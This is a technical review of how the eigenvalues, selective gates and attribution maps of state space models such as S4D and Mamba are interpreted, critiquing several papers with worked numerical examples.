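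If every oscillator has the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, the eigenvectors of K are waves around the ring, each with a different whole number of cycles. In the basis of these eigenvectors, the network is a diagonal linear recurrence. Shikder and colleagues match its eigenvalues to those of S4D-Lin, a common version of S4D in which all modes decay at the same rate and have evenly spaced frequencies. If the input coefficients also match, the two systems are identical.

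The ring shows how the state stores the past. With 64 modes and a step size of 0.01, the default settings in the paper, every mode has a timescale of 200 steps. An input that enters all modes equally starts as a pulse at one node and moves round the ring at 0.32 nodes per step, so the pulse's position shows how long ago the input arrived. After 200 steps the pulse has completed a circuit and shrunk to 37 per cent of its original size. From then on its position is ambiguous, because an input of 1 from 200 steps ago leaves the same state as an input of 0.37 now.

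Shikder and colleagues go further and call the travelling waves a fundamental mechanism by which these models process sequences. The mathematics does not support this, because the waves, unlike the decay rates and frequencies, depend on how the analyst chooses to display the model's state. S4D leaves the eigenvector basis unspecified, as Shikder and colleagues acknowledge, so they chose the ring themselves. The same change of basis turns any diagonal matrix into a ring network, whatever its eigenvalues. Assigning the modes to the waves in a different order would break up the travelling pulse without changing any output of the layer.

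### Energy in a single mode

Shikder and colleagues then trained S4D to classify signals as a 15 Hz sinusoid in noise, a 20 Hz sinusoid in noise, or noise alone. The sinusoids had random amplitudes and phases, and the noise had 12 to 26 per cent more power than the sinusoids. Each class had 300 signals of 900 steps. They computed each mode's energy, the sum of |z|² over all steps. Most modes had similar energies in all three classes, but a few differed clearly. The energy of mode 101 alone separated the classes. It was lowest for noise and differed between the two sinusoids.

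A mode's eigenvalue makes it resonate with inputs near its own frequency. A mode whose eigenvalue has magnitude 0.995 builds up to 200 times the size of an input that rotates at exactly that frequency. If the input's frequency differs by 0.05 radians per step, the mode reaches only about 20 times the input's size and has a hundredth of the energy it would have at resonance.

The experiment is good evidence that the modes contain the information needed for the task. It does not support Shikder and colleagues' further conclusion that the task needs only the linear recurrence, because their analysis computes energy, a squared quantity, outside the model. The model itself averages its features over time before classifying. Without GELU, that average would be linear in the input, and because the phases are random, its expected value would be the same for all three classes. The model therefore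 has to get something like energy from the nonlinearity, through the quadratic term above.

The experiment did not test whether removing mode 101 affects classification, so it does not show that the model uses this mode. The default state has only 64 modes, so the experiment must have used a larger state to have a mode 101. If a step of 0.01 means a hundredth of a second, the S4D-Lin formula gives modes 30 and 40 frequencies of 15 and 20 Hz, and mode 101 a frequency of about 50 Hz.

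### How much the interactions contribute

The test on real data used SelfRegulationSCP1, which contains electrical recordings from the scalp. According to the University of Tuebingen's *Data set Ia*, a healthy subject moved a cursor up or down by making slow brain potentials more negative or more positive. Hugging Face's *SelfRegulationSCP1 (TsFile)* lists 268 training and 293 test trials, each with six channels and 896 steps. The task is to tell the two cursor directions apart.

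Shikder and colleagues trained the readout and final classifier of a single-layer S4D network on these recordings, keeping the eigenvalues fixed. They replaced GELU with polynomials of increasing degree and expanded each power of y into products of modes. They call this a Carleman embedding, after a technique for rewriting nonlinear systems as larger linear ones, though here it amounts to a power series applied to each feature. The linear terms accounted for 83 per cent of the network's performance, and adding the second-order terms raised this to 94 per cent.

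It is not entirely clear what these percentages measure. The figure caption describes them as shares of the output margin, the difference between the scores of the two classes, but the main text describes them as shares of classification accuracy. These measures can differ widely. A model that reproduced 83 per cent of the margin on every trial would classify every trial as the full model does, because only the sign of the margin determines the class. Shikder and colleagues also left misclassified test trials out of the analysis, so the percentages describe only trials that the model classified correctly, and they do not report the model's test accuracy.

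The split between linear and quadratic terms depends partly on the approximation method. Shikder and colleagues rescaled the activations, clipped them to [−1, 1], and fitted the polynomials by weighted least squares. The slope of GELU at zero is 0.5, but a straight line fitted to activations spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of about 0.85. The fitted slope includes some of the effect of the curvature, so the same network could have a larger or smaller "linear share" depending on the range and the weighting.

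This dataset is also likely to favour linear terms. Its classes correspond to slow positive and negative shifts in voltage, and a linear filter followed by an average over time can detect the sign of such a shift. One such dataset is weak evidence of how much interactions matter in language or code, or in a deep model, where each further layer multiplies features that may already be products.

Shikder and colleagues give an example of an interaction, showing that the average real part of z_4 z_8 differs between the two classes. This again shows that information is present, but not whether the classifier uses it. There are 2,016 pairs among 64 modes, so finding one that separates the classes would not be surprising unless they chose it in advance. The real part also has no fixed meaning, because the scale of a complex mode is arbitrary.

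Shikder and colleagues suggest that their formula could predict outputs without running the model. The formula is exact with all its terms, but evaluating it requires the value of every mode at every step, which means running the recurrence. It is also longer than the network it describes. With 64 complex modes (128 real numbers), there are 8,256 possible second-order products and about 11.7 million fourth-order ones. The low-order terms could still be a useful summary if a few of them explain most of the behaviour on harder tasks.

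### Reading kernels as filters

An alternative is to study the kernel, in which the readout has already combined the modes. *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* (Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does this for S4D layers trained to find security vulnerabilities in source code. The data were 22,734 functions from Debian's Linux kernel and the Chromium browser, 2,240 of them vulnerable, and inputs were cut off at 256 tokens. The paper compares six single-layer networks, of which two use only convolutions, which combine a few neighbouring tokens, and four include S4D.

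For each S4D kernel, they measured the largest positive and negative values and the sharpest changes from one lag to the next. They then took the kernel's Fourier transform and recorded the strongest frequency, any others with at least 30 per cent of its magnitude, and the spectral entropy, which is higher when the energy spreads over more frequencies. They interpreted a low-pass kernel, one that favours slow variation, as a sign of long-range dependence.

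| Network | Strongest frequency (cycles per token) | Period (tokens) | Spectral entropy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D alone | 0.18 | 5–6 | 3.94 | 87.0 |
| Depthwise convolution and S4D | 0.086 | 12 | 3.97 | 87.2 |
| Convolution and S4D | 0.14 | 7 | 4.21 | 86.2 |
| State memory replay and S4D | 0.02 | 50 | 3.79 | 88.0 |

State memory replay multiplies the output of a convolution by the original token embeddings and passes the product to S4D. With this method, the S4D kernel was low-pass and the network had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. After a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, the kernel was band-pass, favouring a middle range of frequencies. After an ordinary convolution, the kernel's energy was spread widely. The abstract also mentions high-pass kernels, but none of the four kernels in the results is labelled high-pass.

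The kernels differ, which is evidence that what comes before a recurrence affects how it filters its input. These differences are only weakly linked to performance. The four S4D networks span less than two points of F1, and the plain convolution, with 87.7, beat three of them. The best network's accuracy was 0.6 points higher than the plain convolution's, or about 14 functions in a test set of roughly 2,270. Answering "not vulnerable" every time would be about 90 per cent accurate, higher than any of the six networks. The ranking does not follow dominant frequency either, since S4D on its own had the highest frequency but not the lowest score.

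A more basic problem is that a mode's frequency does not determine its range. The phase of its eigenvalue sets the frequency, and the magnitude sets how long the mode lasts. *State Space Models for Event Cameras* (2024) masks modes by frequency, using the imaginary part of their continuous rate, so that a trained model can run at a higher sampling rate without distortion. A mode with eigenvalue 0.5 is low-pass but has almost vanished after five tokens. A mode with magnitude 0.995 and a period of 5.6 tokens has the same dominant frequency as the standalone S4D kernel, yet its timescale is 200 tokens. The kernel's dominant frequency therefore cannot establish Ravikumar and colleagues' conclusion that S4D alone learned only short-range dependencies.

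The Fourier magnitudes also discard the lag. A kernel that copies the current token has the same flat magnitude spectrum as one that copies the token from 100 steps ago. To find out how far back a layer reaches, it is better to look at the lags where the kernel itself is large.

In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, a follow-up from the same group, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out that a kernel can have a sharp peak at one frequency while most of its energy lies elsewhere. They therefore classify kernels by their magnitude-weighted average frequency and their ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency content, instead of by their dominant frequency. This corrects that weakness, but the method still uses only Fourier magnitudes and treats low frequency as long range. They also set the thresholds by inspecting the same models' kernels, and acknowledge that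 other models may need different ones.

Wu and colleagues studied CodeSSM, a 12-layer model with one forward and one backward S4D kernel per layer. Activations encoded program structure best in layers where one kernel was high-pass and the other low-pass. After the model was trained on type inference (predicting variable types), the forward kernels in some early layers shifted towards higher frequencies, and the activations encoded less of the program's structure. Wu and colleagues attribute CodeSSM's weak results on this task to the shift.

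Part of their explanation is that CodeSSM multiplies the outputs of its two kernels. They argue that if both kernels are high-pass, the multiplication amplifies high frequencies and may bias the model further towards nearby tokens. But by the sum-and-difference rule, the product of two high-frequency signals can be slow. For example, a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 has the highest possible frequency, but multiplying it by itself gives a constant. Knowing whether each kernel is high-pass or low-pass is therefore not enough to determine which frequencies the next layer receives.

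Wu and colleagues also added a short convolution in parallel with S4D, which raised the type-inference score from 59.2 to 60.0 and a code-search score from 25.3 to 30.3, averaged over three runs. Using eight kernels per direction instead of one raised the scores further, to 61.2 and 31.3. These improvements support the diagnosis only indirectly. The version with the convolution had more high-pass kernels in its early layers than the original, although Wu and colleagues had treated such kernels as a cause of the problem. They explain that the added high-pass kernels are paired with kernels covering lower frequencies. That may be right, but the convolution could also help for reasons unrelated to the S4D kernels.

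### What the theory of universality implies

Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* that one diagonal linear recurrence followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) can approximate any sufficiently smooth map from an input sequence to an output sequence of the same finite length, as long as each output depends only on inputs up to that point. The recurrence must have enough modes, and the MLP, a nonlinear network that applies the same function at every position, must be wide enough.

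The proof has two steps. The recurrence first stores the whole input without loss, and the MLP then computes the required function from what is stored. The first step is linear algebra. Take two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 and input coefficients of 1. After inputs u_1 and u_2, their values are

z_1 = 0.9u_1 + u_2

z_2 = 0.5u_1 + u_2

Subtracting z_2 from z_1 gives u_1 = (z_1 − z_2)/0.4, and u_2 follows. Neither mode alone is enough to recover u_1. In the same way, N modes determine N inputs whenever the eigenvalues are distinct, because the matrix that maps inputs to modes (a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row contains the powers of one eigenvalue) is then invertible.

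The accuracy of the recovered inputs depends on the eigenvalues. With 0.99 and 0.98, the same subtraction gives u_1 = (z_1 − z_2)/0.01, so an error of 0.001 in one mode becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered input. With 1 and −1, the divisor is 2, so the error halves. Complex eigenvalues allow this kind of spacing for longer sequences. If N eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle, the mapping is a Fourier transform and does not magnify relative errors. With real eigenvalues, the worst-case magnification grows exponentially with N. The MLP width that the theorem guarantees is sufficient also depends on the eigenvalues, because it grows with the square of the norm of the reconstruction map.

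Orvieto and colleagues tested the storage step on images of handwritten digits, each read as a sequence of 784 pixels. With random eigenvalues drawn from the whole unit disk, they could reconstruct only the most recent pixels from the final state, but keeping the magnitudes between 0.99 and 1 let them recover the whole image. Training the recurrence and the decoder together gave nearly perfect reconstructions with just 256 modes, which is possible because images are compressible. The case for complex eigenvalues applies mainly to time-invariant models trained from scratch. Orvieto and colleagues note that real eigenvalues work well for Mamba on next-token prediction.

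The theorem implies that a layer's eigenvalues place almost no constraint on the function it computes. Two layers with the same set of distinct eigenvalues can support very different functions if their MLPs differ, and two layers with different eigenvalues can support the same function. For example, Shikder and colleagues kept the eigenvalues fixed at their initial values throughout training, so everything their model learned about the brain recordings was in the readout and the classifier. The model's spectrum reveals how long its modes last, but nothing about what it learned about cursors or brain potentials.

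How much the nonlinear part contributes also depends on the task. Orvieto and colleagues trained single-layer models to imitate systems of differential equations. A purely linear readout was fairly accurate for a predator-prey model, but no linear readout learned anything useful for the chaotic Lorenz system. Because results varied widely between training runs, they reported the best of six for each setting. The experiments therefore show more about what such models can represent than about what training usually finds. They do suggest that the 83 per cent linear share from the brain recordings should not be expected elsewhere.

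Universality is an existence result, and its proof assumes exact arithmetic. For unstructured inputs, the state needs as many numbers as the sequence contains, and the MLP may also have to grow with the sequence length. A real layer has far fewer modes than a long text has tokens and stores them with rounding errors, so its eigenvalues restrict which inputs remain recoverable and how accurately.

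*State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (Wang and Xue, 2023) gives another proof of universality, which multiplies the outputs of several linear recurrences. Each product adds interactions between more inputs, much as higher powers of y do in the expansion of GELU. The paper also proves that if every layer is stable and the functions between layers have bounded slope, the influence of an old input still fades at least exponentially fast in the long run, although the nonlinear functions can greatly change what the model does with that input.

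## How selective gates change a mode's timescale from token to token

Mamba computes its step size from each token, so a mode's timescale in tokens varies over the sequence, although its continuous decay rate stays constant. How much of an earlier input survives in a mode depends on that rate and on the step sizes of all the tokens since.

### The gate

For one channel with input x_t and one of its modes with rate a, the released code of Mamba computes

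z_t = (a linear function of the features at token t) + bias

Δ_t = ln(1 + e^(z_t))

λ_t = exp(Δ_t a)

h_t = λ_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

Softplus, the function in the second line, is always positive. It is close to z_t when z_t is large and close to zero when z_t is strongly negative. B_t and the readout coefficients C_t are also linear functions of the features at token t.

The step size appears twice in the last line, inside λ_t and in front of B_t, so a larger step both erases more of the old state and writes the current token more strongly. The gate alone cannot do one without the other, but the strength of the write also depends on B_t and x_t. A token with a large step and a small B_t x_t mostly erases, while one with a small step and a large B_t x_t adds to the state and erases little.

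Gu and Dao chose softplus because it reproduces the gate of older recurrent networks. Take a single mode with a = −1 and B_t = 1, and write σ for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then λ_t = e^(−Δ_t) = 1/(1 + e^(z_t)) = 1 − σ(z_t). Under the zero-order hold, the conversion rule in the Mamba paper, the input coefficient is 1 − e^(−Δ_t), which is σ(z_t). With g_t = σ(z_t), the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

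The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) writes the update for any negative rate a in the same form. Each token moves the mode a fraction 1 − λ_t of the way towards a target, B_t x_t/|a|, so a mode that starts at zero never exceeds its largest target in magnitude.

The released code does not have this property, because its input coefficient grows in proportion to Δ_t without limit. For a = −1 and a step of 3, the zero-order hold gives a coefficient of 0.95 and the code gives 3. Both rules erase 95 per cent of the old state at that step, but the code writes three times the target value. A large activation in a released Mamba model may therefore be due to a large step as much as a large input.

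### Accumulated step size

Since each eigenvalue is an exponential, multiplying them to get a mode's gain between positions s and t adds their exponents:

λ_(s+1) · λ_(s+2) · … · λ_t = exp(a(Δ_(s+1) + Δ_(s+2) + … + Δ_t))

The gain depends on the sum of the step sizes, not the number of tokens. A mode shrinks to 1/e of its size whenever the accumulated step size grows by 1/|a|, which may take one token or a thousand. Humphries and Midgley describe this as the mode contracting at a constant rate in accumulated time.

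Suppose two modes, with rates of −1 and −0.1, already store an input in their states. The layer then processes 100 tokens with a step size of 0.01 each, followed by one token with a step size of 3.

| | Accumulated step size | Left in the mode with a = −1 | Left in the mode with a = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 tokens with Δ = 0.01 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| After one more token with Δ = 3 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.67 |

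The last token causes as much decay as 300 of the earlier ones. The faster mode has a timescale of 100 tokens during the first stretch and a third of a token at the last token. The slower mode's timescale falls from 1,000 tokens to about three.

The last token also writes 300 times as strongly as each token before it. If B_t x_t = 1 at all 101 tokens, their writes total 3.03 in the faster mode after decay, with 0.03 from the first hundred tokens. In the slower mode they total 3.7, with 0.7 from the first hundred. So the slower mode has kept two thirds of the original input, but most of what these tokens added came from the last one. A high gain means that old content has survived, but that content may still be a small part of the state.

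Averaging a mode's eigenvalues over a text gives the wrong gain. For the faster mode, the mean eigenvalue over the 101 tokens is 0.981, which raised to the 101st power is about 0.14, nearly eight times the true gain of 0.018. A histogram would show 99 per cent of the eigenvalues close to 1 and one close to 0, although the token with the eigenvalue close to 0 accounts for three quarters of the accumulated step size. Averaging the step sizes avoids this error because their average times the number of tokens is the sum in the exponent.

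#### What the modes of a channel share

All the modes in a Mamba channel use the same Δ_t, so the ratio of their decay rates never changes. In the example, the slower mode's gain is always the faster mode's gain raised to the power 0.1, over any span of any text. The gate can speed up or slow down a channel's modes only together, so it cannot erase the slower mode while preserving the faster one. Mamba initializes the rates in a channel with 16 modes to −1, −2 and so on, down to −16. With these rates, whenever the slowest mode keeps 90 per cent of an input, the fastest keeps 19 per cent. An analyst who knows the rates and the accumulated step size can compute all 16 gains, so recording each mode separately adds no information about retention.

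Gu and Dao describe a large step as a reset that lets the model discard irrelevant history, for example at the boundary between two documents. Slower modes need larger steps. Reducing a mode to 1 per cent of its size takes a step of 4.6 if its rate is −1, but 46 if its rate is −0.1. In the released code, a step of 46 also multiplies the input by 46, so resetting a slow mode without adding a large new input to it requires a very small B_t x_t at the same token.

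Different channels can have different step sizes, but these are not independent. In the simplest version that Gu and Dao describe, the layer computes one number from the token and passes it to every channel, so that all channels can ignore the same token. The more general version computes several numbers from the token, far fewer than there are channels, and each channel's z_t is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a bias.

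Mamba-2 has one step size and one rate for each head, but *TIDES* (2026) points out that it otherwise handles time exactly as Mamba does. Mamba-3 computes both the step size and the rate from the token, so its gain depends on the sum of the products Δ_t a_t rather than on the accumulated step size alone. Gu and Dao had expected little benefit from token-dependent rates, because the rate affects the recurrence only through its product with the step size. Lahoti and colleagues found that fixed and token-dependent rates performed similarly in Mamba-3. But Mamba-3 has one decay per head, so this result does not show what would happen in Mamba, where token-dependent rates could vary the otherwise fixed ratios between the timescales of a channel's modes.

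#### Small errors in the gate

Humphries and Midgley prove that slight changes to the gate's values at every token do not build up over a long text, provided the changes are small in proportion to the step sizes. If two runs of one mode have the same starting state and the same targets, none larger than M in magnitude, and their step sizes never differ by more than a factor of 1.1, then their states never differ by more than 0.2M, however long the text is. This is because a token with a tiny step barely changes the state, so a proportional error in that step also has little effect.

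The proof assumes the zero-order hold, and Humphries and Midgley extend it to the released code for models whose step size has an upper limit. The theorem covers one mode with given gates. For whole blocks, where a change in the input also changes B_t, C_t and everything around the recurrence, their bounds were more than 100,000 times larger than any change they could produce by attacking two small trained models. The theorem supports reading a mode from slightly inaccurate gates, but the bounds for whole blocks are too loose to show much in practice about how stable a block is.

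### When eigenvalues can be multiplied

Multiplying a mode's eigenvalues from token to token works because Mamba's matrices are diagonal. In a general time-varying system, the eigenvalues at each step may not show whether the state will grow or decay. For example, let P have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and let Q have rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). All their eigenvalues are zero, and applying either matrix twice reduces any state to zero. But if the system alternates between them, P turns the state (0, 1) into (2, 0), and Q turns that into (0, 4), so the state grows fourfold every two steps.

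This happens because the matrices have different eigenvectors, so Q moves what P leaves in one direction into another. Diagonal matrices all have the coordinate axes as eigenvectors, so each mode stays in its own coordinate and its gain is the product of the numbers that multiplied it. The rotations in Mamba-3 also avoid the problem, because each pair of coordinates turns in the same plane at every token, and rotations in one plane share their complex eigenvectors. Gated DeltaNet lacks this guarantee because its state matrix is not diagonal and varies with the token.

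Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, revised in 2026, state the result as an identity for the whole layer. If the matrices at all steps share one set of eigenvectors, then

y_t = D_t u_t + Σ_j C_t V⁻¹ G(t, j) V B_j u_j

Here u_j is the input at position j, the sum runs over all positions up to t, and D_t is a direct path from input to output. V converts the state into modes, and G(t, j) is a diagonal matrix of each mode's gain between j and t. The proof substitutes the recurrence into itself, and V and V⁻¹ cancel at every step. In Mamba the state is already in modal form, so V is the identity matrix.

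In a selective model, these products are only part of the gain from input to output, because B_j and C_t stand outside them and both depend on the input. Rickenbach and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call the products the gains of the input-output map. Suppose a mode holds 90 per cent of an input when the readout coefficient is 0.1, and later holds 50 per cent when the coefficient is 1. The input's contribution to the output rises from 0.09 to 0.5 times its original size in the mode, although the product has fallen. Rickenbach and colleagues also conclude that recurrent models cannot re-amplify earlier inputs, which is true of what a Mamba mode holds but not of what the layer outputs.

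The same caution applies when they use the identity to compare eigenvalue histograms across six architectures. These histograms show how often the gate erases, but not which inputs came before and after the erasure or whether they were read out at a later token.

They also propose using a token's eigenvalue to measure its importance, because the influence of a token with a low eigenvalue soon disappears. Their own identity does not support this, since the gain for input j starts at position j + 1, so the eigenvalue at j multiplies what came before input j, not input j itself. In Mamba, a low eigenvalue comes from a large step, which writes the token more strongly, so low eigenvalues would more likely mark the important tokens. They tested the measure on 890 images with an attention model, and greying out pixels with eigenvalues near 1 caused about five times as many misclassifications as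 greying out pixels with low ones. That model's eigenvalues are ratios of successive normalising terms, not the output of a Mamba gate, so applying the result to Mamba would require a separate test.

#### The assumption of orthonormal eigenvectors

The identity as stated requires V to be orthonormal, meaning that the eigenvectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Mamba, S4D and the LRU meet this condition because they store their states in modal form, but S4 does not. A real matrix can have real orthonormal eigenvectors only if it is symmetric. Even if complex eigenvectors are allowed, the HiPPO matrix from which S4 starts is far from meeting the condition, because the matrix that diagonalises it has the enormous entries described earlier.

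The identity still holds, because the proof needs only that V has an inverse and is the same at every step. But without orthonormal eigenvectors, small gains do not imply a small response. For example, the matrix with rows (0.99, 1) and (0, 0.98) has eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98. An input of 1 in the second coordinate produces a value of about 25 in the first coordinate 69 steps later, when the gains of the two modes are only 0.50 and 0.25. With orthonormal eigenvectors, the state could not have grown at all. For S4, then, the products describe each mode correctly but do not limit how strongly the layer responds.

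### The recurrence as an attention matrix

To find how much one token contributes to the output at another, the gain has to be combined with B and C. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, a paper first posted in 2024, do this by unrolling the recurrence into a matrix with one row for each output position and one column for each input position. In a channel with N modes, the entry for output t and input s is

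α(t, s) = Σ_n C_t[n] · exp(a_n(Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t)) · Δ_s B_s[n]

Entries for later inputs are zero. The output of the recurrence, excluding the direct path, is this matrix times the channel's inputs. An attention layer in a Transformer also multiplies its inputs by a matrix computed from the text, so Ali and colleagues call α a hidden attention matrix. C_t corresponds to the query and Δ_s B_s to the key. The exponential has no direct counterpart in standard attention because it depends on all the tokens in between.

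To make this comparison clearer, they replace softplus with a function that returns zero for negative inputs. This simplification is unsafe for calculation, and the exact formula above doesn't need it. A step size of 0.01 corresponds to z = −4.6, so the first hundred tokens in the earlier example would all count as steps of zero. The mode with a rate of −1 would then appear to keep all of its content instead of 37 per cent. Mamba's initial step sizes, between 0.001 and 0.1, all come from negative values of z, so they would also become zero.

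The matrix includes the B and C terms that a list of gains leaves out, and it lets analysts reuse methods developed for Transformers. One is attention rollout, which averages the matrices within each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the path around the layer, and multiplies the results across layers. Ali and colleagues tested it on image classifiers by blacking out patches in order of their rank. When they removed the highest-ranked patches first, the area under the accuracy curve was 18.8 for a vision Mamba and 20.6 for a comparable Transformer (lower is better). When they removed the lowest-ranked patches first, it was 41.9 for Mamba and 43.5 for the Transformer (higher is better). Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would explain both differences. The maps locate relevant parts of an image, but these scores do not show that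 the maps describe Mamba's computation as well as attention maps describe a Transformer's.

The matrix does not show what individual modes contribute, because each entry is a sum over modes and the terms can cancel. Suppose two modes have rates of −1 and −0.1, the accumulated step size is 1, and the products of their readout and input coefficients are 1 and −0.4. The modes contribute 0.368 and −0.362, so the entry is 0.006 and the map shows almost no connection. Removing either mode would make the entry about sixty times larger in magnitude. Ali and colleagues write out a separate matrix for each mode, but their maps use only the sum.

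Rollout then averages over channels, which can cause further cancellation because the entries can be negative. Attention weights in a standard Transformer are never negative, and each row sums to 1, so averaging them is less risky. Ali and colleagues average because there are so many matrices. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels in a layer, each with N mode matrices, while the comparable Transformer has three heads.

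### Attribution beyond the recurrence

The matrix is also limited because it leaves out the rest of the Mamba block. The short convolution makes column s refer to a blend of token s and the few tokens before it. Every channel also counts equally, even one that the output projection discards. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) also object that there are too many maps to inspect and no principled way to get one map per layer.

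Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, follows each token's contribution through the whole block. It splits the convolution by source token, applies the matrix, multiplies by the gate and then applies the output projection. This gives a vector for each pair of tokens, and one version of the method uses the vector's length as the strength of the connection. The split can't be exact because a SiLU activation follows the convolution, and the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. They use the sum of the SiLUs anyway, and the resulting error grows in later layers. A translation model that they retrained without this activation had no such error and translated about as well.

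Small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens provide a test of these methods, because the earlier token that each output should depend on is known. For Mamba-2, the hidden attention matrix recovered these connections with an average precision of 0.49, while LaTIM reached 0.86. For Mamba, the same version of LaTIM gave a smaller improvement, from 0.36 to 0.41. This is good evidence that the parts around the recurrence matter when tracing information between tokens. It is weaker evidence about the exact route the information takes, because the expected pattern comes from the task and not from independently examining how the model copies.

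Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, raise a different objection, that attention scores can be misaligned with the features that determine a prediction. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards through the layers until each input has a share. The shares should add up to the score, but in Mamba the simplest version of the method breaks this rule at the SiLU activations, the selective recurrence and the output gate. For example, the gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the method counts the product twice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by treating half of the product as a constant. In the recurrence, they treat the eigenvalues, input coefficients and readout coefficients as constants.

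No method is best in every comparison. Pitorro and Treviso tested word alignment in translation against human-made alignments. For the smaller of two Mamba models, they report error rates of 0.84 for the hidden attention matrix, 0.50 for MambaLRP and 0.46 for LaTIM. LaTIM's figure comes from its best layer, while MambaLRP combines all layers. When LaTIM also combined all layers, its error rate rose to 0.68. On the copying task, MambaLRP had an average precision of only 0.22, below the hidden attention matrix. Ali and colleagues report that, when outlining objects in images, their own gradient-based attribution method labelled 74.7 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 71.2 per cent for MambaLRP.

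LaTIM also sums over modes, though it would not have to. With the gate values fixed for a given text, everything in the block after the recurrence is linear (apart from a constant offset in Mamba-2's normalisation), so an analyst could trace each Mamba mode's term separately to the block's output. This would show which modes cancel and which reach the output. In Mamba-2, the analyst would separate the terms by head.

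A more serious omission is that the hidden attention matrix does not show how much earlier input a token's gate erases. In the worked example, suppose that the last token has a step size of 3 but B_t = 0, so it writes nothing and its column in the matrix is zero. Without that token, the faster mode would hold 37 per cent of the original input instead of 1.8 per cent. LaTIM and MambaLRP do not capture this effect either, because they hold the gates at the values computed for the text. Measuring how much a token erases requires changing its step size and running the model again.

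## How initialisation and training shape the eigenvalues

A trained model may have timescales that its task does not require. Training starts from eigenvalues that a designer chose, and on at least one benchmark, models with visibly different trained spectra reach almost the same accuracy. Studies differ on how far eigenvalues move during training, partly because they use different models and starting points.

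### Where the eigenvalues start

A common way to initialise a neural network is to fill an N × N matrix with independent normal numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/N. If N is large, the eigenvalues spread evenly over the unit disk. Half of them have a magnitude below 0.71, or a timescale of less than three steps, and only 2 per cent have a magnitude above 0.99. Orvieto and colleagues instead initialise the LRU by sampling eigenvalues evenly by area from a ring between two circles. With radii of 0.9 and 0.99, every timescale lies between 9.5 and 99.5 steps.

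S4D usually starts from one of two fixed schemes, which set the continuous rate of mode n (counting from 0) as follows:

S4D-Lin: a_n = −1/2 + iπn

S4D-Inv: a_n = −1/2 + i(N/π)(N/(2n + 1) − 1)

The S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv initialisations both give every mode in a channel a magnitude of e^(−Δ/2) and a timescale of 2/Δ steps. Each channel has its own Δ, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so timescales usually range from 20 to 2,000 steps. The two schemes differ in their frequencies. With 32 modes, S4D-Lin places four below 10 radians per unit of continuous time. S4D-Inv places 24 below 10, and its fastest mode is at 316.

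The HiPPO matrix that S4 starts from has quite different eigenvalues. It is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −1, −2 and so on down to −N. With 64 modes and a step size of 0.01, the eigenvalues per step run from 0.99 down to 0.53, and none of the modes oscillates. Dropping the low-rank correction gives every mode a magnitude of 0.995 and makes the modes oscillate, but the kernel barely changes when the state is large.

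In *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) object that the step size Δ in these schemes controls both decay and frequency. In S4D-Lin, mode n completes n turns per timescale whatever the value of Δ, so reducing Δ to lengthen the memory also slows every oscillation in proportion.

A large step also causes aliasing, where different continuous frequencies become the same frequency per step. With Δ = 0.1, mode 12 of S4D-Lin turns by 1.2π per step, which is equivalent to −0.8π. Mode 8 turns by 0.8π, and the two modes are duplicates because the output takes the real part, so the sign makes no difference. Only 11 of the 32 modes in such a channel are distinct at initialisation, and the channel's behaviour does not determine how weight is divided among duplicates.

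Solozabal and colleagues propose a scheme called S4D-DFouT, which sets the eigenvalues per step directly:

λ_n = exp(−ξ/2 + 2πin/N)

S4D-DFouT spaces the phases evenly around the circle and gives the decay its own trained parameter, ξ. In a comparison of initialisation schemes, a layer with 1,024 modes and no decay had to reproduce a signal 1,000 steps late. S4D-Lin worked well with a step size of 0.002, because all its modes then return to their starting angles after exactly 1,000 steps and add up to a spike. With a step size of 0.003, they realign after 667 steps, and the learned kernel was distorted. S4D-DFouT reproduced the delay without any step-size tuning.

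### Learning near the unit circle

Long memory requires magnitudes close to 1, where small errors in an eigenvalue have large effects. A mode multiplies an input from k steps ago by λ^k, and the derivative of λ^k is kλ^(k−1), so errors matter most for old inputs that the mode still retains. Under random input of unit variance, the typical change in the state per unit change in a real λ is

√(1 + λ²) / (1 − λ²)^(3/2)

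The table compares this sensitivity with the typical size of the state. Its last column uses the LRU's parameter ν, which sets the eigenvalue's magnitude to exp(−exp(ν)).

| Eigenvalue | Typical state | Change in state per unit of λ | Relative to the state | Relative change per unit of ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 16 | 7.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 501 | 71 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 15,800 | 707 | 0.71 |

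A tenfold increase in a mode's timescale makes its state about thirty times as sensitive to its eigenvalue λ. When λ is 0.999, changing it by 0.001 changes the state by about 70 per cent of its typical size. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks: Vanishing and Exploding Gradients Are Not the End of the Story*, treat this sensitivity as an obstacle to learning long memory even in a stable network. A small update can change the loss sharply, so a learning rate that suits fast modes may be far too large for slow ones.

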